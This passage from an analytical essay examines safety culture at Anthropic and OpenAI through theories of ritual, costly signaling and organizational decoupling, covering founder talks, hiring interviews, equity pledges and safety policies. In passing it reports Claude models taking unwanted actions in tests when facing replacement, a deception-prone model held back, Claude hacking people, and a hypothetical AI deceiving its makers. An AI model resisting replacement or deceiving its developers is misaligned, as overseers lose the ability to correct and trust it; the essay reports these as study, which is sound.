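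By Rappaport's standard, an evaluator in the audience who only listens to a talk does not commit to anything. Amodei makes statements in front of thousands of witnesses, so if the ritual binds anyone to a rule, it should be him. He said he wants a reputation for "telling the company the truth", and staff could hold him to that.

He explains the talks mostly in terms of mission and loyalty. He wants employees to agree on what the company is for, to believe that its leaders are sincere, and to trust that their colleagues are there for the right reasons. He contrasted this with other AI companies, where he said people were fighting one another. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, former employees said that Amodei's sense of historic mission had increased their loyalty. The report compares the atmosphere inside the company to a bunker.

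There is still reason for caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that, in the same month as the interview, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The company blamed competition and the absence of regulation. An ethnographer would have learned more from the question period at the next talk than from the talk itself. If employees asked Amodei to reconcile the change with what he had told them before, and he had to give reasons they could dispute, the gathering was helping to hold the company to its norm, but if an hour of candor mainly made the change easier to accept, it was helping the company depart from that norm. Amodei said that people at the company constantly debate how best to accomplish the mission, which is consistent with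 either interpretation.

### What the culture interview asks for

Everyone who applies to Anthropic goes through a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee said the company gives interviewers suggested questions rather than a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and what they did about it. Two former employees said the stock question was not part of the process in their time, although Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said there was a culture interview from the first day.

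The question about stock is a weak way to find out what applicants really think. The desired answer is obvious, and some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had told the interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock became worthless, and that this answer seemed to be poorly received. If that story spreads, later applicants will know what to say.

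The interview might still work as a rite of passage. A new employee has told a colleague that safety comes before the share price, and may find it awkward to argue the reverse a year later. Only one person heard this, so the commitment is much weaker than one made by dancing at a Maring festival. The effect on the interviewers could be larger, because they have to explain the company's values to strangers repeatedly.

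The stock question tests whether an employee would accept a decision by the company's leaders to stop. It doesn't test whether the employee would object if the leaders failed to stop when they should, which is the more likely problem in a company racing its competitors. The question about a moral quandary comes closer to testing this, because it gives an applicant who once refused an order or reported a boss a chance to say so. The interviewer's reaction would reveal a lot about whether Anthropic wants such people.

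Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls a lunch at its office in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He was still leaning towards a contract at OpenAI, and he told one of Anthropic's founders that the government would act on AI far too late. The founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov thinks this was when he decided to join. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge away two-thirds of his equity. Vendrov wrote little down at the time and warns that emotional scenes are easier to remember, but the scene he remembers as decisive was about Anthropic's influence and its claim to be the right group to have it.

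### Whose founding story

New employees also learn a company's values from the stories people tell about it. In *The Uniqueness Paradox in Organizational Stories* (1983), Joanne Martin and colleagues found that companies tell much the same few stories while believing that their own make them special. In one common type, a junior employee catches the boss breaking a rule. At IBM, a young security guard stopped the chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., because he had the wrong badge, and Watson waited while somebody fetched the right one. When a receptionist at the cosmetics company Revlon told the founder, Charles Revson, that nobody could take away the sign-in sheet, he fired her.

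Each story gives a newcomer a fairly exact idea of whether rules apply to those at the top, even if the events didn't happen as told. A story similar to IBM's, but with an evaluator holding up a release while an executive waits, would help a safety norm. Anthropic's best-known story, about its founders leaving OpenAI, gives less guidance on whether leaders must follow the rules.

Anthropic's founding story has several versions. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said that he and a few colleagues had their own vision of how to make AI and what a company should stand for, so they went off and founded one. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Amodei had also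 clashed personally with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a report that 凤凰网 translated, a person who often talked to the founders at the time said that opposition to Altman held the group together, and that the belief that he would bring about the end of the world turned out to be a very productive rallying cry.

The version of the founding story about vision supports devotion to a mission. The version about OpenAI's carelessness could support caution, since its heroes gave up good positions over safety. But it also casts OpenAI as the villain, and the easiest conclusion to draw is that the technology would be safer in Anthropic's hands. An employee who believes that has a sincere, safety-minded reason to oppose any delay that lets OpenAI get ahead. Which conclusion employees draw probably depends on who tells the story and when, and a fieldworker could find out by listening to how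 they use it in arguments about release dates.

Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that having seven founders who carry the company's values lets it grow much larger without losing those values. The founders can repeat the founding story to more people, but because they are its heroes, the story is awkward to use for questioning their decisions.

### Interviews with retired models

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to interview its models before retiring them. Staff ask each model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, but the company did not promise to act on those preferences. It also promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's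 answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral. Its responses included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more support for users attached to particular models. In response, Anthropic wrote a procedure and published a support page.

Anthropic's practical reason for this was that some Claude models had taken unwanted actions in tests when they faced replacement, and gentler treatment at retirement might make such behavior less likely. It also said that models' welfare might matter morally. In Trice and Beyer's terms, the interview is a rite of passage with an unusual subject, and the people who conduct it will go on working at the company after the model is retired.

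Retirement interviews are a way to practice consideration for models, which is different from caution about them. The two may support each other. An interviewer has to ask a question whose answer nobody has settled, and a team that does this regularly might become more willing to admit what it doesn't know. But evaluators who think of a model as a colleague could find it harder to believe a result showing that it deceives people, or to recommend shutting it down. *‘Having Their Say’ in AI. Altman, AI Researchers & Big Tech* (Parekh, 2026) reports a related worry from Altman, who wrote in October 2026 that he was uncomfortable with people giving AI models religious force or surrendering human judgment to them, and called it a safety issue. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but the worry is reasonable. Researchers could check it by giving the same troubling transcripts to evaluators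 who conduct retirement interviews and to similar evaluators who don't, then comparing their ratings.

### Chants and a burned effigy at OpenAI

The most theatrical scenes come from OpenAI, and the journalist Karen Hao is the main source for them. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees (Fortune, 2025). Many of the scenes involve Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who was then chief scientist. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that he led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. The phrase caught on, and employees made a Slack emoji for it.

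This was a good ritual by Collins's standard because people stood together, chanted in rhythm and took home a symbol they could use every day. They were celebrating the approach of AGI, so the chant strengthened belief in the mission and had little to do with restraint. Sutskever did connect AGI with danger in other settings. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection, but he still planned for its release.

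Burning the effigy was much more explicitly about safety. At a retreat for OpenAI's leaders, Sutskever set fire to a wooden figure he had commissioned from a local artist to represent "unaligned" AI, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023), which relayed The Atlantic's account from two people familiar with the event. Hao adds in her book that he told the audience to imagine that OpenAI had built an AI it believed to be good, then discovered that the AI was deceiving the company. He said OpenAI would have a duty to destroy it.

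That is a definite rule, and it resembles OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back the deception-prone GPT-6.1 Astra. It would be a mistake to credit the bonfire for that decision, because Sutskever had left the company two years earlier, many of the employees in 2026 had never attended such a retreat, and the researchers who raised concerns had test results to support them. The bonfire may have influenced the decision if people at OpenAI still told the story, which interviews could establish.

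A harder test of what employees had absorbed came much earlier, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever delivered the news. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the company's mission. Anthropic's interviewers ask applicants to imagine a very similar outcome, and when it seemed about to happen at OpenAI, nearly all employees opposed it.

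The case is an imperfect test of caution, because the board never named a specific danger and employees had little time to learn why it had acted. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Still, the chants and the talk of mission had not persuaded them to accept the board's authority, which OpenAI had set up to protect that mission. Money and loyalty to colleagues and to Altman seem to have mattered more, and the signers could tell themselves that they were the ones saving the mission.

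At least some people at OpenAI seem to have sincerely believed in safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent two years there, and in *Openness on OpenAI* he wrote that he never found a room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. The people he met were smart, earnest and "dead serious" about getting AI right, although he mostly dealt with those interested in safety. He thought it fair for outsiders to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives.

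### What happens when the company doubles in size

Anthropic has had to pass on its culture to many new people quickly. Amodei put its size at 2,500 in February 2026, and Nolan reported in Fortune that it had more than 5,000 employees by late November. If the two figures count the same kinds of staff, at least half of the company had been there for nine months or less. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A source told Axios that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

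Nolan's article appeared soon after Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Hours before trading began, Daniela Amodei said in a speech that Anthropic differed from other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. That day more than 100 protesters, including a researcher who had resigned in September, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. A company spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic had sought a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it still held to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

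The reply restates the company's values without addressing whether newcomers share them. The criticism is also weakly supported, since five mostly anonymous sources can't represent 5,000 people, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Theories of ritual still give some reason to expect trouble. Any number of employees can watch a founder's talk on a screen, but shared attention and mood are harder to maintain at that size, and new employees probably learn more from the ten people they work with. If most of those ten are also new, a newcomer has few examples of a longer-serving colleague delaying something for safety.

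However, growth does not have to weaken caution. The early staff came largely from the AI safety community and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A group with so much in common may enforce its norms strongly but also share blind spots. Engineers from aviation or banking might bring stricter testing habits than the founders had. In a survey on commitment to the mission, their arrival would show up only as a loss of commitment.

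### Is it a religion?

Several people have described the labs in religious terms. In a report translated by 凤凰网, an Anthropic investor called Amodei more of a religious leader than a chief executive, and a former OpenAI executive said the safety team there had felt like a priesthood. The executive was recalling 2019, when the team's fear that GPT-3 might already amount to AGI held up a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft for months. Palazzolo reports in *The Cult of Anthropic* that some researchers find the company's staff "cultish", and hears religious overtones in Amodei's talks.

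Hao applies the comparison to the whole industry. She speaks of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, she describes two factions of an AGI religion, one expecting utopia and the other the destruction of humanity. She argues that both believe AGI is coming soon and conclude that they need to control it themselves.

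This explains how people who fear a technology can work long hours to build it, and how groups with nearly the same beliefs can become bitter enemies, as Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's leaders did. It also explains why talk of danger so easily becomes a claim to leadership. In many religions, those who best understand a danger have the right to guide everyone else through it. The word "priesthood" was probably an insult, but the episode behind it involved a safety team with enough standing to delay a very large deal, and most safety teams would like to have that much standing.

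In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and complains that some voices in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. In the same essay, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" for humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects strongly to the "quasi-religious" label in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that it attacks people's status without addressing their arguments, and that it is ironic coming from the head of a company named Anthropic. He points out that the claim that powerful AI could kill everyone is about physical consequences, so it may be correct even if it sounds like prophecy.

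Mowshowitz is right that how people came to hold a belief, or how loudly they chanted it, doesn't settle whether it is true. The employees at the 2022 holiday party, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, were celebrating very fast progress in AI, and that forecast has held up well. Hao goes too far in describing the belief in imminent AGI as pure faith, since people could check it against what the models did, and some did so for a living. Nearly every side now uses the label against its opponents. Amodei uses it against those more worried than he is, Altman has come close to using it against Anthropic, and Hao uses it against both camps.

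But his objection applies to using the comparison to judge whether AI is dangerous, and is weaker against using it to study how companies behave. Durkheim thought secular groups have sacred things too, and his theory applies to a football club or a parliament as readily as to a church. A researcher can accept every argument for AI risk and still want to know whether employees feel free to contradict the founder in front of 2,000 colleagues. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) himself calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but probably still inadequate, and that judgment needs evidence about how the organization works.

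The word "religion" is rather imprecise for that purpose. It covers both monks who hold their abbot to a written rule and followers who do whatever a prophet tells them, and much of what an outsider would want to know about an AI lab is which of these it resembles. Members of either community might sing together every morning, so an observer would have to be there when the leader wanted something the rule forbade to tell them apart.

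## Pledges and sacrifices as evidence of commitment

Outsiders rarely see what happens when a lab's leader wants something the rules forbid, so they tend to judge a lab by what it has visibly given up. Labs encourage this. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic with a list of nine things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business. Such a list can be good evidence of commitment, depending on who actually bore the losses and what they got in return.

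### When a sacrifice is informative

A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked it. Suppose two labs both say they put safety before profit, and only one means it. The committed lab would gain 10 units from being believed, because it wants customers, careful researchers and people to listen to its warnings. The uncommitted lab would gain 6, because it only wants customers. Each can make a public sacrifice of c units, and observers will believe any lab that makes it.

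If c is 8, the committed lab comes out 2 ahead and the uncommitted lab would lose 2, so only the committed lab makes the sacrifice, and observers are right to believe it. If c is 4, both labs make the sacrifice and observers learn nothing. If c is 12, neither lab makes it. Observers can tell the two labs apart only when 6 < c < 10, that is, when c is more than the uncommitted lab would gain from being believed and less than the committed lab would gain. Sosis (2003), in *Why aren’t we all Hutterites?*, used a similar model to work out how demanding a religious ritual must be to keep out free riders, who want the benefits of a group without contributing to it.

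A sacrifice that looks as if it costs 8 can still fail.

| What happens | Cost to the committed lab | Cost to the uncommitted lab | Who makes the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab bears the full cost | 8 | 8 | Only the committed lab |
| The lab later gets half of it back | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Investors cover 5 of the 8 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Customers pay more for a trusted brand, so the uncommitted lab gains 9 from being believed | 8 | 8 | Both |
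| The lab only promises to pay, and breaking the promise would cost it 3 in embarrassment | 8 | 3 | Both |

Reputation is the hardest case to judge, because every signal is meant to be believed. It becomes a problem when a good reputation is so commercially valuable that a lab would make sacrifices for it without caring about safety. Revocable promises are flawed because they burden an honest lab more than a dishonest one.

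Nobody can assign such numbers to a real lab, but the example shows what to ask and why "uncommitted" needs a definition. Someone who mainly wants to be rich won't give away a fortune, but someone who mainly wants to build the most powerful AI before anyone else might, and that person could be the bigger danger.

### What people learn from watching leaders

Costly signaling explains how observers decide whether to trust someone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked how they come to share that person's beliefs. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), he argued that learners evolved to check words against actions, because people can easily say things they don't believe and anyone who simply accepted what prestigious people said would be easy to manipulate. If a woman tells you that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe, you should be more convinced once she has eaten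 one.

Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. A display has to be something a person wouldn't do if she were lying, but it doesn't have to be a sacrifice. Someone who says a mushroom is safe and then eats it loses nothing if she is right. Henrich tested his predictions against existing historical and anthropological records, which fit the theory but can't rule out other explanations.

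In a lab, this would mean that employees learn more about safety from what leaders accept than from what they say in a fortnightly talk. An executive who visibly accepts a delay she argued against gives a much better display of commitment than the IBM chairman who waited a few minutes for the right badge. Staff can also learn the opposite lesson if they see a leader skip a review that everyone else has to go through.

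### Why sacrifice helped religious communes

The best-known test of costly signaling in whole communities concerns nineteenth-century American communes. Members shared work and often property, so each was tempted to leave the work to others, and communes that could not solve this problem dissolved. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler used historical records of 83 communes to count the demands each made of its members. These included giving up things such as alcohol, tobacco, meat, jewelry or contact with outsiders, and doing unpleasant or binding things such as fasting, sitting through public criticism, or handing over one's belongings on joining.

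Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but there was no such relationship among secular communes. If sacrifice worked only by keeping out people who weren't serious, it should have helped both kinds of commune last longer.

Sosis and Bressler's explanation, which draws on Rappaport, is that religious rules rest on claims nobody can test, so members are less likely to ask whether a rule is worth the trouble. A secular commune that bans meat has to give a reason, such as health or saving money, and members can dispute it. Orbiter's *Why Did Evolution Allow Religion?* similarly argues that religion anchors norms because "you can’t bargain with gods." *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) describes another theory, that religious members expect their main reward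 in the next life, while secular members expect to be better off now and leave if they aren't.

Long survival may partly explain the long lists of requirements, since a commune that lasted for decades had more time to add rules and to leave records of them. The evidence that religious communes generally last longer is also weaker than it once seemed. An earlier study of 143 communes found that 63% of religious ones lasted ten years, against 17% of secular ones. But when Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000 and allowed for other differences, religion had no significant direct effect. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, owned their land, or had already lasted a long time. The researchers also recorded whether communes charged a joining fee or shared income, and neither is among the factors they found to matter.

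This is only a partial refutation, because the data came from a voluntary directory that left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group that holds property in common. Those are some of the most demanding communities in the country. Five years is also a short time to wait for a commune to fail.

An AI company counts as secular in this comparison. It justifies its sacrifices with arguments about risk and competition, and its leaders can reconsider when the arguments change, as Anthropic did when it revised the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. If Sosis and Bressler are right, asking for more sacrifices will not by itself make such a company's norms last. A lab also shouldn't want its safety rules to be sacred, since it will sometimes discover that a test measures the wrong thing. It could instead make the rules harder to negotiate away by giving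 an outside body the power to enforce them, or by writing them into contracts.

Sosis and Bressler measured how long communes survived, not whether they kept to their founding purpose. A lab could use shared sacrifice to build a loyal workforce that stays for decades while the lab's safety commitments slowly disappear.

### Equity pledges and rice and beans

When Anthropic hired Vendrov in 2022, the recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity and added that all the cofounders had done so. He found it a bit ambiguous whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. That ambiguity makes his pledge weaker evidence of commitment, because a candidate who cared only about money would also have agreed if he thought refusing might lose him the offer and all of the equity.

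Vendrov also remembers an evening when the company brought in a sushi chef. The next day, a cofounder wrote on Slack that the dinner had made him uncomfortable and set the wrong tone. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar," he wrote, adding that he would prefer that the office just serve rice and beans.

The founder sacrificed nothing by sending the message, and the same office stocked what Vendrov considers the best croissants in the country. By Henrich's standard, employees should have given more weight to what the kitchen served the following month than to the message. The message could still have influenced them, since a founder was telling roughly forty people what he disapproved of. But he was objecting to luxury, and living on rice and beans would not stop physicists from building a dangerous machine as fast as anyone else.

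The founders' own pledges involve much more money. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes it as stating that the seven cofounders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. When the shares went on sale in November, the pledged equity was worth $112 billion. But the pledges are not binding. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided.

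This is the last row of the table. The founders have made the promise publicly and repeatedly, so breaking it would embarrass them badly, but the pledges average $16 billion each, and someone who wanted the money might accept a lot of embarrassment to keep it. Lawyers would probably insist on similar wording for any personal promise in a prospectus, so the wording does not suggest that the founders plan to back out, but it does make the pledges weak evidence until they pay. Restrictions on selling after the share offering cover some of their shares until as late as November 2027.

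Even if the founders fulfilled their pledges in full, they would keep most of their power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders jointly own holds a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how to cast that vote. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

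A good argument for this arrangement is that founders who care about safety need votes to protect it from shareholders who don't. But under the pledge, founders give up money and keep control, so it is decent evidence against greed but doesn't show much about whether they would slow down.

A pledge of shares also gives the donor an unselfish reason to want a high share price. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. For each share they pledge, the company adds one share, or three if they have been there longer. These gifts and the company's charitable fund were together worth about $144 billion in late November. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cut the amount going to charity by about $14 billion. An employee who has pledged most of her stock could therefore oppose a delay purely for the sake of the charities.

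The matching shares also affect the signal by making giving more attractive to someone who wants to direct money to a favorite cause at the other shareholders' expense. But they don't pay the employee back, so a pledge she cannot withdraw would still be a sacrifice.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The October exchange began after someone leaked to the press a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that the company's defense of the draft did not address the central issue. He listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought a safety-minded company would not do. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei replied on October 21 in a long post.

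Mowshowitz sets out both lists. Calvin's first four items concern speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and was spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research, and its model Claude was leading 26% of AI development tasks. The next two concern safety documents, the revised Responsible Scaling Policy and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company. The last three are a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked people; a remark that "you can’t do safety from second place"; and the draft bill.

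Amodei's list began with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. He also cited strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos models, an essay on AI policy, a clash with the Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed safety reports, and the charitable fund. He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and defended the two framework changes as necessary flexibility. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better, but he thought his list far outweighed Calvin's.

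The Mythos delay passes the test fairly well. Anthropic had the models in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense until June, when it had better safeguards. Amodei wrote that this probably used up much of a lead of several months. A company can't recover that time or pass the loss on to anyone else. But keeping a model back because it is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Mowshowitz, who gives Anthropic credit for what it gave up, thinks that in several of the nine cases other legitimate considerations forced its decision, some of them hidden from the public. A lab that feared lawsuits over hacking might have waited too. Delaying a general release also need not slow a lab's own research if its staff can use the model in the meantime.

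The biological safeguards may be better evidence, although they are less dramatic. Amodei said biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The burden recurs every day, and the customers who bear some of it are annoyed rather than impressed. An uncommitted lab would be under constant pressure to relax the filters. Outsiders can also check whether it has by sending the model harmless biology questions, but they can't check most of the other items on the list this way.

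The charitable fund is the largest item in dollars but one of the weakest signs of caution. A lab could be generous with its profits and still be reckless about how it made them. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into the fund, worth about $74 billion in late November. All the shareholders bore the cost, so the founders, who own roughly a tenth of the company, paid roughly a tenth of it. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not announced when it will pay anything out. The money may well do a lot of good for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

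For Calvin's list, the test works in reverse. An act counts against Anthropic only if a committed lab would have been much less likely to do it than an uncommitted one. The computing deals are weak evidence by this test. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy holds that a company can raise the industry's standards only from the frontier, so a committed lab that believed this would buy the same chips as an uncommitted one. That defense is reasonable, but if commitment to safety requires staying at the frontier, almost nothing Anthropic does to stay there could count as evidence against its commitment.

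The deals also make later sacrifices more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it will have to pay for largely by selling access to new models. It might not be able to afford a delay in 2028 that it could have afforded in 2026. In that sense, the contracts are also a costly signal that Anthropic intends to keep going.

The draft bill is more informative, partly because Anthropic did not expect the public to read it. It would have overridden some state laws and required the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the company was trying to balance the need for speed in an emergency against the risk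 that the power to block models would be abused. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left the states free to regulate, and he promised to revise that part. Mowshowitz replied that an AI disaster might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. He thought the court requirement looked like a choice to put business first.

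Anthropic's weak draft bill is evidence against its commitment, though less so than if it had lobbied against regulation altogether. A committed lab could have offered a weak bill because it thought a strong one would fail, but Anthropic had very little to lose by asking for more in a private draft, and it was under no public pressure to ask for less.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin remarked that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have treated them as proof of greed. He is probably right about some of the nine. Imagining OpenAI in Anthropic's place is just as useful a check on Amodei's list, because those employees might also have dismissed a four-month delay at OpenAI as a publicity stunt.

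### Who is watching

In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Vendrov offers an explanation that fits both lists. He argues that the company tries to gain power, but only in ways that don't make it look like the villain. He thinks it makes serious sacrifices, and that its people want to look good to themselves, to one another, to thinkers they admire and to history. On this account, a better reputation compensates the company for what it gives up.

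Vendrov's evidence is a few months in a junior job and his own reading of events since, so this is closer to a hypothesis than a finding, but a fieldworker could test it. If he is right, Anthropic should make larger sacrifices where people it respects will hear about them than in decisions nobody will see, such as how long to let a worrying internal experiment run. If the company is committed in the stronger sense, the audience should make little difference. Religions may have reduced this gap between public and private sacrifice by asking for rituals that no one else observes. Such rituals can't impress anybody, but Sosis's model suggests they may deepen the performer's belief.

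Sacrifices can also affect the people who make them. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Amodei's reply shows how this could happen, since he weighs the two lists as if good deeds can outweigh bad ones. That is a fair way to judge a company's overall record but a poor way to decide whether to release a particular model, because delaying one model in February does not make a different model safe in October.

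A lab's promise to sacrifice profits would be unusually credible if made to investors, because they might punish the lab for it. On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose. But Mowshowitz read the rest and concluded that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also found that it would not slow down alone and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A plain statement that Anthropic would hold back its best model for a year if the tests went badly would have been better evidence of commitment than most of what Amodei listed, because it might have lowered the company's share price.

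## When safety documents and teams satisfy outsiders without changing the work

Anthropic made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy: it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Some critics concluded that the company's promises had never been worth much, while Anthropic maintains that the policy led it to build stronger safeguards. Both could be partly right, because a document can change one part of a company's work without changing the rest.

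### Why organizations adopt structures they hardly use

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why organizations in the same field have similar departments, plans and job titles, even when nobody can show that these improve the work. They argued that organizations depend on outsiders for money, permission and recruits. Outsiders usually can't judge the work itself, so they look for whatever they believe a responsible organization has. People expect a university to have certain departments, for example, however few students enroll in them.

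Structures that please outsiders can get in the way of daily work, so organizations keep the two apart. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely, describe their goals vaguely, and count whatever is easy to count. A hospital can report how many patients it treated without reporting how many it cured. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They thought it depends on people assuming in good faith that everyone else is doing their job properly, so nobody has to lie. In an AI lab, evaluators might assume that the policy team chose the danger thresholds carefully, while the policy team assumes that the evaluators would object if the tests were poor.

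Amodei's "race to the top" relies on a similar process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is probably right that practices spread this way, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But Meyer and Rowan would expect rivals to copy what recruits can see. A recruit can read a published framework but can't easily find out whether it has ever delayed anything.

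### A policy nobody follows and a practice that doesn't work

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. An organization may adopt a policy and not carry it out, which leaves a gap between policy and practice. Or it may carry out the policy without achieving what it was for, which leaves a gap between practice and purpose. They thought the second kind was becoming more common. Outside monitoring has made it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies, but monitors seldom ask whether the policies work.

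*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which labs usually publish such results.

Anthropic's biological tests show how a safety practice can stop serving its purpose. In its post explaining the February revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. To its credit, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though it still did not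 know how high the risk was.

An inspector can find a gap between policy and practice by comparing a company's records with its promises. That comparison won't reveal practices that no longer serve their purpose, because the records will all be in order. The people most likely to know about this problem are the evaluators who have stopped believing that a test means much.

### Audits, disaster plans and compliance offices

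In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described one way that monitoring can fail to examine the work itself. As auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities, auditors encountered work they couldn't judge, such as surgery or teaching, so they checked whether the organization had its own system for checking that work. This reassured people and encouraged organizations to spend time producing records that an auditor could follow.

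Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," so a reviewer could confirm that a risk report reached the board without asking whether its conclusions were correct. Such a review is still useful, since a company in a hurry may well skip steps. The policy also provides for outside experts to examine the reasoning in a risk report. But Anthropic only has to arrange this if the trust that appoints much of its board asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and leaves important information out of the public version.

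Plans can be as reassuring as audits. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage, which he called fantasy documents. Oil companies in Alaska had a plan for cleaning up a very large spill, but when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Planners, many of whom believe their own plans, often make such disasters seem manageable by comparing them to smaller ones that people have handled.

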